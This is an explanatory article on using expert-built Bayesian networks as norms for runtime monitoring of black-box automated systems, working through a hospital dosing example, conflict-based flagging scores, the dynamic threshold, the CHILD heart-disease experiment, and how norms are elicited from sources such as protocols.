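# Bayesian networks as norms for monitoring automated systems: eliciting and encoding expert knowledge

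## What it means to use a Bayesian network as a norm

Normative monitoring checks an automated system while it runs. People who know the setting where the system works write down what they expect of its outputs, and a separate program compares each output with those expectations and flags poor matches. These expectations can be written as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with a table of probabilities attached to each one. The network then serves as a norm, a model of which outputs are acceptable for a given input in a given context. Engineers have long used Bayesian networks to detect unusual events. Their use as norms for other automated systems is newer and comes mostly from a small group at Utrecht University, which has published on it since 2022.

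*Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) introduces the problem with a hospital example. Developers train a treatment-recommendation system on patient data from several hospitals, because more varied data should give the best performance on the general task. A hospital that then uses the system has its own protocols, which may call for a different recommendation, so its staff should not always take advice that is accurate in general. The developers' performance figures don't measure whether the system follows those protocols.

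Something similar happened with Watson for Oncology, an IBM treatment adviser that drew on experts and test cases from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, entered the records of 165 lung cancer patients from a Beijing hospital and compared Watson's advice with the treatment each patient had received. The two agreed in 73.3% of cases. Twenty-eight of the mismatches were due to two drugs, icotinib and nedaplatin, which Chinese regulators had approved and American regulators had not. When the researchers counted each drug as equivalent to its nearest substitute on Watson's list, agreement rose to 90.3%. Watson's first choice for many patients was also an immunotherapy drug that China had not approved when they fell ill. The study measured agreement with past treatment,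 not quality of care, and part of the gap arose because the patients entered hospital between 2014 and 2018, while the software version dates from 2019. But a drug's legal status depends on the place and the year, and cannot be inferred from tumour data. A systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reports similar causes in breast cancer, where reimbursement limits and missing drug approvals caused much of the disagreement.

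### Why the expectations have to come from people

Anomaly detection is the obvious tool for catching odd outputs. An engineer builds a model of normal behaviour, usually from data, and flags whatever departs from it. *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* describes a network, learned from past treatment plans, that gives the probability of, say, 25 radiation sessions for a lung tumour. A probability below a cut-off such as 0.05 marks the plan as a possible error. The scoping review *Machine learning for medication error detection* covers checkers that likewise treat atypical prescriptions as possible errors. These models are descriptive, meaning that they represent what usually happens.

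Onnes argues that a descriptive model is the wrong tool for the hospital's problem. The treatment recommender is already a model, learned from data, of how patients fall ill and how doctors treat them. A monitor that learned normal behaviour from data would model the same process. Comparing the two could reveal where one of them fits the process badly, but not a practice that the hospital forbids if both had learned it. The monitor needs information that the recommender lacks. Onnes calls this information prescriptions, which are expectations that people state for a specific context, and a model built from them is prescriptive.

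This is a conceptual argument with no experiment behind it, and I think it is somewhat too strong as stated.

Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, concede that the two kinds of model can coincide, since a rule that everyone follows is also a statistical regularity. A hospital with good compliance could learn much of its norm from years of records. But a protocol that came into force last week has no records, and if staff often break a rule, a model learned from the records would treat the breaches as part of the norm. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) likewise requires any system that learns norms to distinguish how often a behaviour occurs from its normative status.

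People also answer differently when asked whether something breaks a rule than when asked only about the facts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) recruited crowd workers to label images and short texts under four invented codes, such as a school meal policy and an apartment building's rules on dogs. One group read the rule and judged whether each item broke it. Another group only reported facts (is the dog large?), and the researchers derived violations from those answers by if-then logic. The factual answers produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the factual group what the judgement was for did not close the gap, and models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations. These were lay people giving yes-or-no answers, so the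 result does not apply directly to specialists stating probabilities, but it suggests that a norm built from factual answers may flag more violations than its makers want.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can pick up local rules by themselves. Each model joined a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary rule, which it had to infer from other agents' behaviour and from public sanctions. The best model at this, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when it was told the rule. This favours writing norms down, although a grid world with instant sanctions is very different from a hospital ward. Sometimes it will be better to state the rule to the system directly and do without a monitor. But many monitored systems take no instructions in words, a hospital often cannot alter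 a product it has bought, and even the informed model failed in about one episode in eleven.

Onnes deliberately leaves the choice of expectations outside the monitor. A bank that wants to monitor its loan decisions for fairness must first define what it counts as fair, and the monitor only checks outputs against that definition.

### The parts of the framework

Onnes and her co-authors define the framework's three parts in terms of probability distributions. A joint distribution over some variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values.

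The monitored system takes input variables I and returns an output O. The framework treats the system as representing an unknown joint distribution P_S(I, O). The monitor has access only to the system's inputs and the output returned for each, so the system's inner design does not matter. The only assumption that Onnes, Dastani and Renooij make about the system in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* is that it performs its general task very well.

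The normative model represents a joint distribution P_N(I, O, C, H), which its builders know completely. It shares the input and output variables with the monitored system and adds at least one context variable C, which the monitored system does not use but which affects whether its output is acceptable. It may also contain hidden variables H, which are not observed but link the others. The Utrecht researchers illustrate this with an existing network for diagnosing congenital heart disease from information reported over the telephone. Four reported findings are the inputs and the disease is the output. The context variables are the child's age and whether the child lacked oxygen at birth, and the remaining 13 variables are hidden.

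The monitoring process takes each input-output pair as it arrives, sets the context variables to their current values, and uses P_N to score how well the output fits the input in that context. It raises a flag if the score crosses a threshold for poor fit.

A monitor that checks the system against the norm at run time, rather than once before deployment, deals only with the cases that occur. It also keeps working if the system goes on learning and its behaviour shifts. Onnes finds measures that compare two whole distributions, such as relative entropy, of limited use because they require either full access to the monitored system or a run of both models on every possible case.

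### Bayesian networks and the dose example

In this example, doctors give a drug in a standard or a reduced dose. An automated system recommends the dose based on the severity of the illness (mild or severe). The hospital's specialists also care about kidney function (normal or impaired), because they want most patients with impaired kidneys to get the reduced dose. Severity is the input, Dose is the output and Kidney function is the context variable. The numbers below are invented and have no clinical meaning.

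A Bayesian network starts with a directed graph, in which each variable is a node and arrows connect some of the nodes. The graph must have no cycles, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. In the dose example, arrows run to Dose from Severity and from Kidney function. Onnes, Dastani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* that the graph formally encodes only which variables are independent of which. An arrow therefore need not represent a cause, although modellers often draw arrows in the causal direction. Severity and Kidney function have no arrow between them and no common parent, so in this network they are independent, and the probability of severe illness, P(severe), is 0.4 in both contexts.

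Every node also has a conditional probability table, which gives the probabilities of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Severity has no parents, so its table holds just 0.4 for severe and 0.6 for mild. The table for Dose has four rows:

| Severity | Kidney function | P(standard) | P(reduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | normal | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| severe | normal | 0.95 | 0.05 |
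| mild | impaired | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| severe | impaired | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Kidney function also needs a table, which gives the probability q that a patient's kidneys are impaired. The value of q does not matter for most of what the monitor does.

The graph and the tables together define the joint distribution. The probability of any full combination of values is the product of one entry from each table, which mathematicians call a factorisation:

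P(Severity, Kidney, Dose) = P(Severity) × P(Kidney) × P(Dose | Severity, Kidney)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability that a patient is severely ill, has impaired kidneys and gets the standard dose is therefore 0.4 × q × 0.30 = 0.12q. The factorisation saves little work with three variables, but it saves much more as variables are added. A full joint distribution over twenty yes-or-no variables needs 1,048,575 numbers, while a network in which no node has more than two parents needs at most 80.

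Any other probability follows by adding and dividing. To find how likely the standard dose is when the kidneys are impaired and severity is unknown, add the two matching combinations, 0.12q for severe and 0.6 × q × 0.10 = 0.06q for mild, and divide the sum by q, the probability of impaired kidneys. The q cancels:

P(standard | impaired) = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18

P(standard | normal) = 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86

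We can also calculate probabilities against the direction of the arrows. Among patients with impaired kidneys who get the standard dose, the probability of severe illness is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67, up from 0.4 before the dose was known.

Networks can also work with partial evidence, which *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* stresses as an advantage in intensive care, where test results are often missing. But if the kidney result is missing, the probability of the standard dose for a severely ill patient becomes 0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q, where q is the probability of impaired kidneys. If one patient in ten is impaired, that is 0.885, close to the 0.95 for healthy kidneys. The norm still gives the monitor a probability, but the rule about kidneys barely affects it.

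Suppose the automated system recommends the standard dose for a severely ill patient. The normative model gives this output a probability of 0.95 if the patient's kidneys are normal and 0.30 if they are impaired. The system does not use kidney function, so its input and output are the same in both cases. The scoring rule determines whether 0.30 is low enough to flag the output, but interpreting that probability as part of a norm is harder than it looks.

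A rule that patients with impaired kidneys must get a reduced dose would be simpler, but it would flag every standard dose given to such a patient, however severe the illness. The network's probability of 0.30 allows for cases in which the specialists would accept a standard dose. Onnes and her co-authors choose Bayesian networks over rule-based monitors because rules tend to leave out uncertainty.

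This network is a norm because of where its numbers come from and what people use them for, not because of its mathematics. Someone could fit the same graph to pooled records from many hospitals and get 0.70 in the last row, where the specialists put 0.30. The result would be an equally valid Bayesian network, but it would describe practice.

### Why the norm has to be readable

The monitored system may be permanently opaque, because its owner keeps it secret or because nobody can interpret it. Onnes and colleagues want the monitor to be a "glass box" around this black box for a practical reason, which is that people can then correct it. A kidney specialist who has never trained a model can look at the last row of the dose table and object that 0.30 is too high. If the hospital lowers it to 0.20, P(standard | impaired) falls from 0.18 to 0.14, and no other row changes. In reinforcement learning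 from human feedback, by contrast, developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its outputs. As Onnes and colleagues observe, that method reduces what people contribute to data points, and nobody can later find a particular contribution in the finished model and change it. According to the Utrecht project's description, on Utrecht University's page *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc*, transparency also lets stakeholders update the constraints as circumstances change and lets the monitor's users find out which constraint an output has violated.

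The whole network can be hard to follow even when each table is readable. A reader has to calculate even the 0.18, because it appears in no table. *A framework to explain Bayesian models* starts from this difficulty: general-purpose explanation tools can identify the evidence that mattered most, but they do not show how information travels through the network. In a model with twenty variables, experts could approve every table and still be surprised by what the tables imply together.

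The benefit also depends on the quality of the norm. The Utrecht papers on monitoring take the normative model as given, and Onnes and colleagues list methods for eliciting norms from experts and capturing them in a network as future work.

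## Scoring an output against the norm and deciding when to flag it

A normative model supplies probabilities, but staff need to know whether to question a particular output. A flagging rule, made up of a score and a threshold, converts these probabilities into a decision. A team does better to choose the rule before it has a network, because the rule determines which probabilities the experts have to get right. For example, the share of patients who are severely ill affects which doses the monitor flags under some rules but not others, so the experts may not need to estimate it.

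The flagging rule also determines how precise the probabilities need to be. The kidney specialist's correction to the last row of the dose table, from 0.30 to 0.20, does not change any flag under either threshold that Onnes and her co-authors considered for their own score.

In the formulas below, o is the output, i is the complete set of input values and c is the context. Logarithms are natural unless otherwise stated, and the base changes the size of a score but not its sign.

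### The likelihood of the whole case

The most direct score is the probability of everything the monitor has observed, P(o, i | c). The monitor flags the case if this likelihood falls below a cut-off. Onnes and colleagues note in their main paper on flagging rules that anomaly detectors for ships have worked this way.

The likelihood can mislead because it depends on both how common the type of patient is and how well the dose suits the patient. Suppose only one patient in a hundred is severely ill, instead of forty. A severely ill patient with normal kidneys gets the standard dose. The norm gives that dose a probability of 0.95, so the likelihood of the case is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. A mildly ill patient with impaired kidneys also gets the standard dose, which the specialists want to prevent. The norm gives the dose a probability of only 0.10 here, but the likelihood of the case is 0.99 ×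 0.10 = 0.099. The objectionable case is about ten times as likely as the proper one, so any cut-off that flags it also flags the proper one.

As inputs are added, even ordinary cases become improbable. With twenty independent yes-or-no inputs, each evenly split, every possible patient has a probability below one in a million. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey 2013, first published in 1991) concludes that a low probability means something only by comparison with the other combinations that might have occurred. Habbema proposed a surprise index in 1976 to make this comparison. The index is the total probability of all combinations that are no more probable than the observed one, and a case is treated as surprising if the total is small. Habbema suggested a threshold between 1% and 10%. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes the index impractical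 for a large network.

### Jensen's conflict measure

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, looked for a score that a computer could get almost for free while updating a network. They reasoned that observations from one coherent case should support each other. A cough makes a fever more likely, for instance, so the two together should be more probable than the product of their separate probabilities. Their conflict measure compares the two quantities:

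confl(e1, …, en) = log [ P(e1) × … × P(en) / P(e1, …, en) ]

The score for observations e1 to en is 0 if they are independent, negative if they are more probable together than they would be if independent, and positive if they are less probable. A positive score indicates a possible conflict.

Jensen and colleagues give the example of a house with a burglar alarm and a seismometer sensitive enough to register footsteps. The alarm rings, but the seismometer shows no vibration. Neither observation is unusual alone, but together they score 4.5 in base-2 logarithms. Under the network, the pair is therefore about 23 times less probable than it would be if the two observations were independent.

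They also tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. They asked the model's builder for a complete set of normal findings for one thumb muscle, entered them, and got an unexpected conflict of 23.3. The measure splits into local conflicts between groups of findings, which they used to trace the problem to a single value that the builder had written as 200 microvolts instead of 540. Correcting it reduced the total conflict to −1.5.

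This is a good result for a data checker, but a normative monitor has to judge the system's output, and the mistyped value was an input. A monitor built on this measure would have flagged the case even if an automated system had handled the rest of it exactly as the experts wished.

A positive score can also occur when the model is correct. Laskey constructed a table of nine combinations in which the measure is positive 55% of the time even though the model is exactly right. The positive values there are at most 0.03 in base 2, and she shows that the average score under a correct model can never be positive. Large scores, however, are rare when the model is right. Kim and Valtorta (2013), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, first published in 1995, restate her theorem that a base-2 score above K has probability 2 to the power −K if the model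 is right. They print this as an equality, but it is an upper limit. In natural logarithms, at most 5% of cases drawn from the model can score above 3. For a threshold of 0 the limit is 100%, so it gives no protection against false alarms.

Laskey's more lasting contribution is probably her interpretation of the measure as a comparison between two models. A positive score means that a crude model, in which all observations are independent, fits the case better than the network does. She calls the crude model a straw model, since nobody believes it and its only use is to expose a poor fit. Choosing a different straw model can change whether a case is flagged. Kim and Valtorta invented a small network for liver and breast cancer and entered three positive findings, to which the network gave a joint probability of 0.0388. Full independence gave 0.0227, so Jensen's measure showed no conflict.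 Their own straw model, which kept the links between diseases and findings but dropped background factors such as age and gender, gave 0.0551, which is higher than the network's probability and therefore indicates a conflict.

A high score may also come from a case that is rare but genuine. In the burglar example, a flood could have set off the alarm without shaking the house. Jensen and colleagues add Flood to the network with a prior probability of one in a thousand. A flood explains the conflict away if the logarithm of P(flood | observations) / P(flood) exceeds the conflict score, and here the values are 5.6 and 4.5, so it does. The software can run this test on every unobserved variable without anyone proposing a hypothesis. A normative monitor could use it to show staff which unrecorded circumstance might account for a flagged output, although the Utrecht papers do not discuss this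 use.

### IOconfl: leaving out conflict within the input

The hospital wants to know whether the recommended dose fits the patient. Whether the patient's own test results fit each other is a separate question. Onnes and colleagues treat conflict among the inputs as noise and subtract it, which gives the score they call IOconfl:

IOconfl(o, i | c) = confl(o, i1, …, in | c) − confl(i1, …, in | c)

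= log [ P(o | c) × P(i | c) / P(o, i | c) ]

The second line groups the inputs into a single block, i, so the only remaining separation is between the output and the inputs. The joint probability of i appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

In some fixed context, two test results might each occur in a tenth of patients but seldom together, with a joint probability of 0.002 instead of the 0.01 that independence would give. The automated system returns an output with an overall probability of 0.5, which the norm raises to 0.9 for patients with both results. The full measure is log((0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.002 × 0.9)) = log(0.005 / 0.0018) = +1.02, which signals conflict. The conflict between the two test results alone is log(0.01 / 0.002) = +1.61. Subtracting it leaves an IOconfl of −0.59, which means the output fits the norm even though the patient is unusual.

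The full measure can also hide a conflict between the output and its inputs. Suppose the two test results nearly always occur together, with a joint probability of 0.09, and together they lower the output's probability under the norm from 0.5 to 0.1. IOconfl is now log(0.5 / 0.1) = +1.61, but the full measure is −0.59 because the strong agreement between the tests (−2.20) outweighs their conflict with the output. *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2006) reports this masking effect in simulated faults at an oil facility, where every conflict score stayed below 0. Masking is more likely when the inputs are more numerous and more closely related, and automated systems often have many related inputs.

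IOconfl has a simpler form. The joint probability P(o, i | c) equals P(i | c) × P(o | i, c), so P(i | c) cancels:

IOconfl(o, i | c) = log [ P(o | c) / P(o | i, c) ]

The score compares the probability of the output before and after the monitor takes the input into account. Nielsen and Jensen had earlier calculated the same expression for each sensor reading in turn to find which contributed most to an alarm. Onnes and her co-authors instead applied it to one particular variable, the output of an automated system, within a stated context.

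### Why 0 is a poor threshold for IOconfl

Jensen's measure has a natural threshold of 0, which IOconfl also uses. In their first paper on the score, Onnes and colleagues already doubted whether this threshold was suitable. A value above 0 shows only that the output is less probable given the input than without it, and they left open whether this is reason enough to flag the output.

The dose example suggests that 0 is not a good threshold, because it passes the standard dose when its probability is 0.30 and flags it when its probability is 0.80. In the first case, the patient is severely ill and has impaired kidneys. The norm gives the standard dose a probability of 0.18 for patients with impaired kidneys in general and 0.30 for those who are also severely ill. The score is log(0.18 / 0.30) = −0.51, which is below the threshold. In the second case, the patient is mildly ill and has normal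 kidneys. The standard dose has a probability of 0.86 for patients with normal kidneys in general and 0.80 for those who are also mildly ill. The score is log(0.86 / 0.80) = +0.07, which is above the threshold.

The choice of numbers is not the only reason for this. Impaired kidneys make the standard dose improbable for every patient who has them, and P(standard | impaired) = 0.18 already includes that effect. Dividing by the probability for the individual patient removes it from the score and leaves only the effect of severity, which makes a standard dose somewhat more acceptable when the illness is severe.

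Suppose that one patient in ten has impaired kidneys and that the automated system has learned the same overall pattern as the norm, but without kidney function. The standard dose then has a probability of 0.73 in mild illness and 0.885 in severe illness, so the system recommends it to everyone. A threshold of 0 flags that advice for all mildly ill patients and passes it for all severely ill ones. The flags therefore depend only on severity, which the system already uses, and not on kidney function, which was the reason for building the norm.

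When there are only two possible doses, an input that lowers the probability of one must raise the probability of the other. With a threshold of 0, the monitor will therefore flag one of the two doses for every patient whose severity changes these probabilities, even slightly.

Whether this threshold flags a dose can also depend on the hospital's other patients. Suppose the norm has a third level of severity, moderate, and assigns the standard dose a probability of 0.90 for moderately ill patients with normal kidneys. If 60% of patients are mildly ill and the rest divide evenly between moderate and severe, the overall probability of a standard dose is 0.85, so a standard dose for one of these moderately ill patients scores below 0 and passes. If 10% are mildly ill, 20% moderately and 70% severely, the overall probability is 0.925, and the same dose for the same patient is flagged, even though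 the right treatment hasn't changed. A hospital that used threshold 0 would therefore have to estimate its mix of patients and update the estimate whenever the mix changed.

### Deriving the dynamic threshold

To find a better threshold, Onnes and colleagues ask how high the score can get when the system and the norm do not disagree. They work with the ratio inside the logarithm, P(o | c) / P(o | i, c), and make two assumptions.

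The first is that the automated system returns whichever output is most probable according to its own distribution. If there are r possible outputs, their probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/r. For example, the recommended dose must have a probability of at least 0.5 if there are two possible doses, and at least 0.25 if there are four.

The second assumption is that the system and the normative model agree about the variables they share when no context is known. The norm's probability for the returned output, P(o | i), is then also at least 1/r, so the ratio P(o) / P(o | i) is at most r × P(o).

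Now the monitor fills in the context. The norm's probabilities shift, and the ratio may rise above the corresponding limit, r × P(o | c). Onnes and her co-authors take this as the sign that the context has made a difference, and they flag the output if

IOconfl(o, i | c) > log( r × P(o | c) )

They call the right-hand side a dynamic threshold because it changes with the output and the context. Before reaching this threshold, the accepted manuscript mistakenly states that, without context, the ratio can exceed 1 only if 1/r lies between P(o) and the smaller P(o | i). This contradicts the assumption that P(o | i) is at least 1/r, but the derivation of the threshold does not use the mistaken statement.

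Both assumptions can fail. A treatment recommender might choose the option with the lowest expected harm instead of the most probable one, and a system that samples its answers at random will sometimes return an improbable one. The second assumption is harder to check, because nobody outside the system can see its distribution. Onnes and colleagues acknowledge that a flag may come from a general disagreement between the two models instead of from the context. This may not matter much to hospital staff, who would presumably want to hear about either, but they cannot tell from the flag alone which of the two caused it.

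### The rule reduces to a fixed cut-off

Writing out both sides of the dynamic rule shows that it is simpler than it looks. The monitor flags the output when

P(o | c) / P(o | i, c) > r × P(o | c)

P(o | c) appears on both sides and is positive, so it cancels. What remains is

P(o | i, c) < 1/r

The dynamic threshold flags an output exactly when its probability under the norm, P(o | i, c), is below 1/r, where r is the number of possible outputs. This follows from the published formulas. Onnes and colleagues note this condition, though they present the rule as a score with a moving threshold. The score moves by the same amount as the threshold, so context affects the verdict only through P(o | i, c).

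IOconfl with threshold 0 compares the norm with a model in which the output is independent of the input. The dynamic threshold uses a different "straw model", in Laskey's terms, in which every output is equally likely. The monitor then flags an output if it is less probable under the norm than under this uniform model.

The table applies both thresholds to every combination in the dose example, where r is 2 and the cut-off is therefore 0.5.

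| Severity | Kidney function | Dose | Norm's probability | IOconfl | Dynamic threshold | Threshold 0 | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | normal | standard | 0.80 | +0.07 | +0.54 | flag | pass |
| mild | normal | reduced | 0.20 | −0.36 | −1.27 | pass | flag |
| severe | normal | standard | 0.95 | −0.10 | +0.54 | pass | pass |
| severe | normal | reduced | 0.05 | +1.03 | −1.27 | flag | flag |
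| mild | impaired | standard | 0.10 | +0.59 | −1.02 | flag | flag |
| mild | impaired | reduced | 0.90 | −0.09 | +0.49 | pass | pass |
| severe | impaired | standard | 0.30 | −0.51 | −1.02 | pass | flag |
| severe | impaired | reduced | 0.70 | +0.16 | +0.49 | flag | pass |

The dynamic rule reverses both verdicts that looked wrong. It flags the standard dose for the severely ill patient with impaired kidneys, where the score of −0.51 is above the threshold of −1.02, and passes it for the mildly ill patient with normal kidneys, where +0.07 is below +0.54. Its flags for the system that recommends the standard dose to everyone now depend on kidney function. The rule can never flag the output that the norm makes most probable, since that output always has a probability of at least 1/r.

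The reduction simplifies the work of building the network. In the dose example, the share of severely ill patients no longer matters, and neither does the share with impaired kidneys as long as the monitor knows each patient's result. The four rows of the dose table are enough, and for each row the experts need only be right about whether the number is above or below 0.5, so changing 0.30 to 0.20 has no effect. The reduction helps less in a diagnostic network, where arrows usually run from a disease to its symptoms. There the computer must calculate the probability of the disease from several other tables, and an error in any of them can move the result across 0.5.

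If the two models agree without context, the dynamic rule cannot flag anything while the context is unknown, because the derivation guarantees that every returned output has at least 1/r. For example, it would raise no flag for a patient without a kidney test. A hospital would want the monitor to report the missing test separately, so that staff do not mistake the absence of a flag for approval.

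### The CHILD experiment

In 2023, Onnes and colleagues tested three flagging rules on CHILD, the heart-disease network described earlier, which other researchers had built with specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The rules were Jensen's full measure with threshold 0, IOconfl with threshold 0, and IOconfl with the dynamic threshold. Onnes's team computed both measures within the given context, so that Jensen's had the same information as IOconfl.

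In the experiment, the researchers simulated the automated system by reducing CHILD itself to the disease and the four reported findings, summing over the other variables. For each of the 40 possible combinations of findings, this reduced network returned the most probable disease. The researchers then placed each of the 40 pairs of findings and disease in six contexts (three age bands, each with and without a lack of oxygen at birth), which gave 240 cases.

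Jensen's measure flagged 28 of them, IOconfl with threshold 0 flagged 12, and the dynamic threshold flagged five. At least one rule flagged 38 cases, but only one case was flagged by all three. The paper also says that two rules flagged six cases. The totals add up only if those six include the one flagged by all three. That leaves 32 cases that only one rule flagged, so choosing a different rule would have sent staff to largely different patients.

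The rules disagree, for example, on a pair whose findings include no grunting and a patchy X-ray, and whose diagnosis from the system is Fallot, a congenital heart defect. Jensen's measure flags this pair in all six contexts, while IOconfl with threshold 0 flags it in none. The difference between the two scores is the conflict within the input, so Jensen's measure must be flagging the pair mainly because the four findings conflict with each other. The dynamic threshold flags the pair only for newborns of up to three days who lacked oxygen at birth. Since threshold 0 raises no flag there, the findings don't make Fallot less probable than it was before. But Fallot's initial probability is so low in these babies that it stays below the cut-off, which is one in six because the disease variable in CHILD has six values.

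The dynamic threshold flagged five different pairs, each in a single context, while Jensen's measure flagged two pairs regardless of context. By construction, every diagnosis in the experiment had a probability of at least one in six before the context was known, so in all five of the dynamic threshold's flags, only the context can have lowered the probability below that level.

Nobody had labelled the 240 cases as acceptable or unacceptable, so it is unknown whether any of these flags were correct. Onnes and colleagues say that the experiment cannot show one rule to be better than another, since that would have required a judgement on the quality of CHILD and the help of a paediatric cardiologist. They describe the dynamic threshold as conservative, which is accurate for the number of flags in this experiment but does not describe their quality.

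The experiment has further limits. When the context is left out, the simulated system agrees exactly with the norm, so the experiment adopts the second assumption behind the dynamic threshold and cannot test it. CHILD models how heart disease presents, contains no hospital protocol, and is used as a norm only for this exercise. Each of the 240 combinations also counts once, however often it would occur in practice, so the five flags (about 2%) do not estimate how often staff would see one.

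IOconfl and the dynamic threshold do not appear to have been tested since. By June 2023, Onnes and colleagues were describing their current research in workshop slides as constructing normative networks, and their 2024 paper on extending idioms is also about construction. Utrecht University lists the monitoring project as having run until September 2025.

### Is 1/r the right cut-off?

Without a test on labelled cases, the rule has to stand on its logic, and 1/r turns out to be a rather arbitrary number.

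A cut-off of one divided by the number of possible outputs becomes lenient when there are many of them. If a system chooses among 20 treatments, for example, the cut-off is 0.05. Suppose the norm gives one treatment a probability of 0.92 and the system recommends another with a probability of 0.06, while the remaining 18 share the last 0.02. The recommendation passes, although under the experts' model it is less than a fifteenth as probable as the obvious choice.

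A cut-off of 0.1 can also be too strict. Suppose ten antibiotics are almost equally acceptable, and the norm gives one a probability of 0.109 and the other nine 0.099 each. The monitor would flag nine of the ten. If doctors followed the norm exactly and prescribed the drugs in those proportions, it would flag 89% of their prescriptions.

The number of outputs listed affects which ones are flagged, even if nobody uses the extra items. If the dose example gains two options, no dose and a double dose, each with a probability of zero under the norm, r becomes 4 and the cut-off becomes 0.25. The standard dose for the severely ill patient with impaired kidneys, at 0.30, was flagged before but now passes, although the experts' view of the patient hasn't changed. A software engineer who tidied up the list of options could therefore alter the hospital's monitoring without knowing it.

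With two outputs, the dynamic rule has a different problem. It always flags the less probable one, so in the dose table it flags every standard dose for patients with impaired kidneys and every reduced dose for patients with normal ones. This reproduces the blunt kidney rule that the network was supposed to improve on and ignores the exceptions that the 0.30 in the last row allows for. A cut-off of 0.15 would allow those exceptions, flagging only the standard dose for mild illness with impaired kidneys (0.10) and the reduced dose for severe illness with normal kidneys (0.05).

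*Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* bases its cut-off on practical experience and leaves each clinic's quality team to set its own. The dynamic threshold is the same kind of cut-off, but it is based on the number of possible outputs instead of experience. It also ignores the consequences of a missed error or a false alarm, and Onnes and colleagues agree that the final choice of measure and threshold should depend on those consequences.

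Another way to set the threshold comes from computer security. In *Automatic Construction of Anomaly Detectors from Graphical Models*, Ferragut, Darmon and colleagues derive many detectors from one model of network traffic and find that their scores are hard to compare, because a probability that is low for one detector may be ordinary for another. They propose generating many artificial events from the model, scoring them, and giving each detector the threshold that produces a chosen rate of false alarms. A monitor could set a threshold for each context in the same way. However, the chosen rate would hold only if the system produced each output as often as the norm predicts, and a system that always returns its most probable output does not do this.

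Habbema's surprise index may be worth reconsidering. It was impractical because of the number of combinations of observations, but a monitor that judges a single output only has to add up at most r probabilities. Given the patient and the context, it would sum the probabilities of all outputs no more probable than the one returned, and flag the output if the sum is below, say, 10%. The neglected treatment among 20 has an index of 0.08 and would be flagged. Each of the nine near-equal antibiotics has an index of 0.89 and would pass. The standard dose for the severely ill patient with impaired kidneys has an index of 0.30 and would also pass, however many unused doses the list contains. The index is still sensitive to how finely the experts divide the outputs, since splitting one favoured treatment into several variants can raise a rival's index. Onnes and colleagues did not include the index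 in their comparison, and its performance as a rule for normative monitoring is unknown, as is that of the rules they did compare.

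## Deciding what the norm covers and what its probabilities mean

The dose example started with a finished norm, but a hospital has to build its own. It must make several decisions before anyone draws a graph or asks a specialist for a probability. The least obvious is what the probabilities mean. A specialist who enters 0.30 in the dose table might be estimating how often colleagues give the standard dose, how often they should give it, or how likely it is to be acceptable. These estimates can differ widely for the same patient, and a threshold that suits one kind of estimate can be useless for another.

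### Where the expectations come from

Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Monitoring norms*, define a norm as an expected behaviour in a social setting. Onnes splits this into a principle, which states what should or should not happen, and the people and circumstances to which the principle applies. The principle of the kidney rule is simply to reduce the dose. Specifying the people and circumstances takes longer, because the hospital has to decide whether the rule covers children, whether it holds in intensive care, and from what date it applies. Each answer either adds a context variable or restricts the patients for whom staff should use the monitor.

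Hospitals also write their protocols for doctors, not for software. A protocol might require the doctor to read the kidney result before prescribing, which a recommender without access to that result cannot do. The monitor can only check whether a doctor who had read the result could have chosen the recommended dose. Somebody therefore has to turn the doctor's duty into an expectation about the recommender's output, and that person may need the authority to set policy.

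Dastani and colleagues distinguish four types of norm, partly by who issues them and whether they are written down. Legislatures issue legal norms in formal wording. Social norms emerge among people who deal with each other and are usually unwritten. Moral norms come from a person's own reasoning or from standards the person has adopted. Rational norms include the axioms of logic and equilibria in games. The survey concerns communities of people and software agents, and Bayesian networks play little part in it, but the types give a rough idea of how much work a source of norms will take.

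Laws and written protocols are the easiest sources, because a designer can trace an entry in the network to a clause. Onnes regards specified rules such as protocols as the more concrete starting point, and Onnes and colleagues cite an earlier example, a Bayesian network that Zheng, Kang and Kim based on clinical practice guidelines in 2006. But an instruction to "consider" a reduced dose doesn't include a probability, so specialists still have to say how strong the advice is.

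Customs are harder to elicit. Dastani and colleagues give the example of how much work coworkers expect of each other. Coworkers may criticise or exclude someone who does too much or too little, but nobody has written the limits down. A designer has to ask people about such norms, and they may report habits instead of obligations. Some practices are so familiar that experts can't state them, and these may be discovered only when an expert objects to a particular output.

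Sources can also contradict each other. Suppose the protocol requires a reduced dose but senior doctors usually give the standard one. The table can hold only one number for this case, and interviewing more doctors will not settle which source has authority. Utrecht University's project description also lists limited resources as a source of constraints, along with laws and ethical or societal considerations. An expectation that arose from a drug shortage should be dropped when the shortage ends, but this is hard to do unless the designer has recorded the reason for the number.

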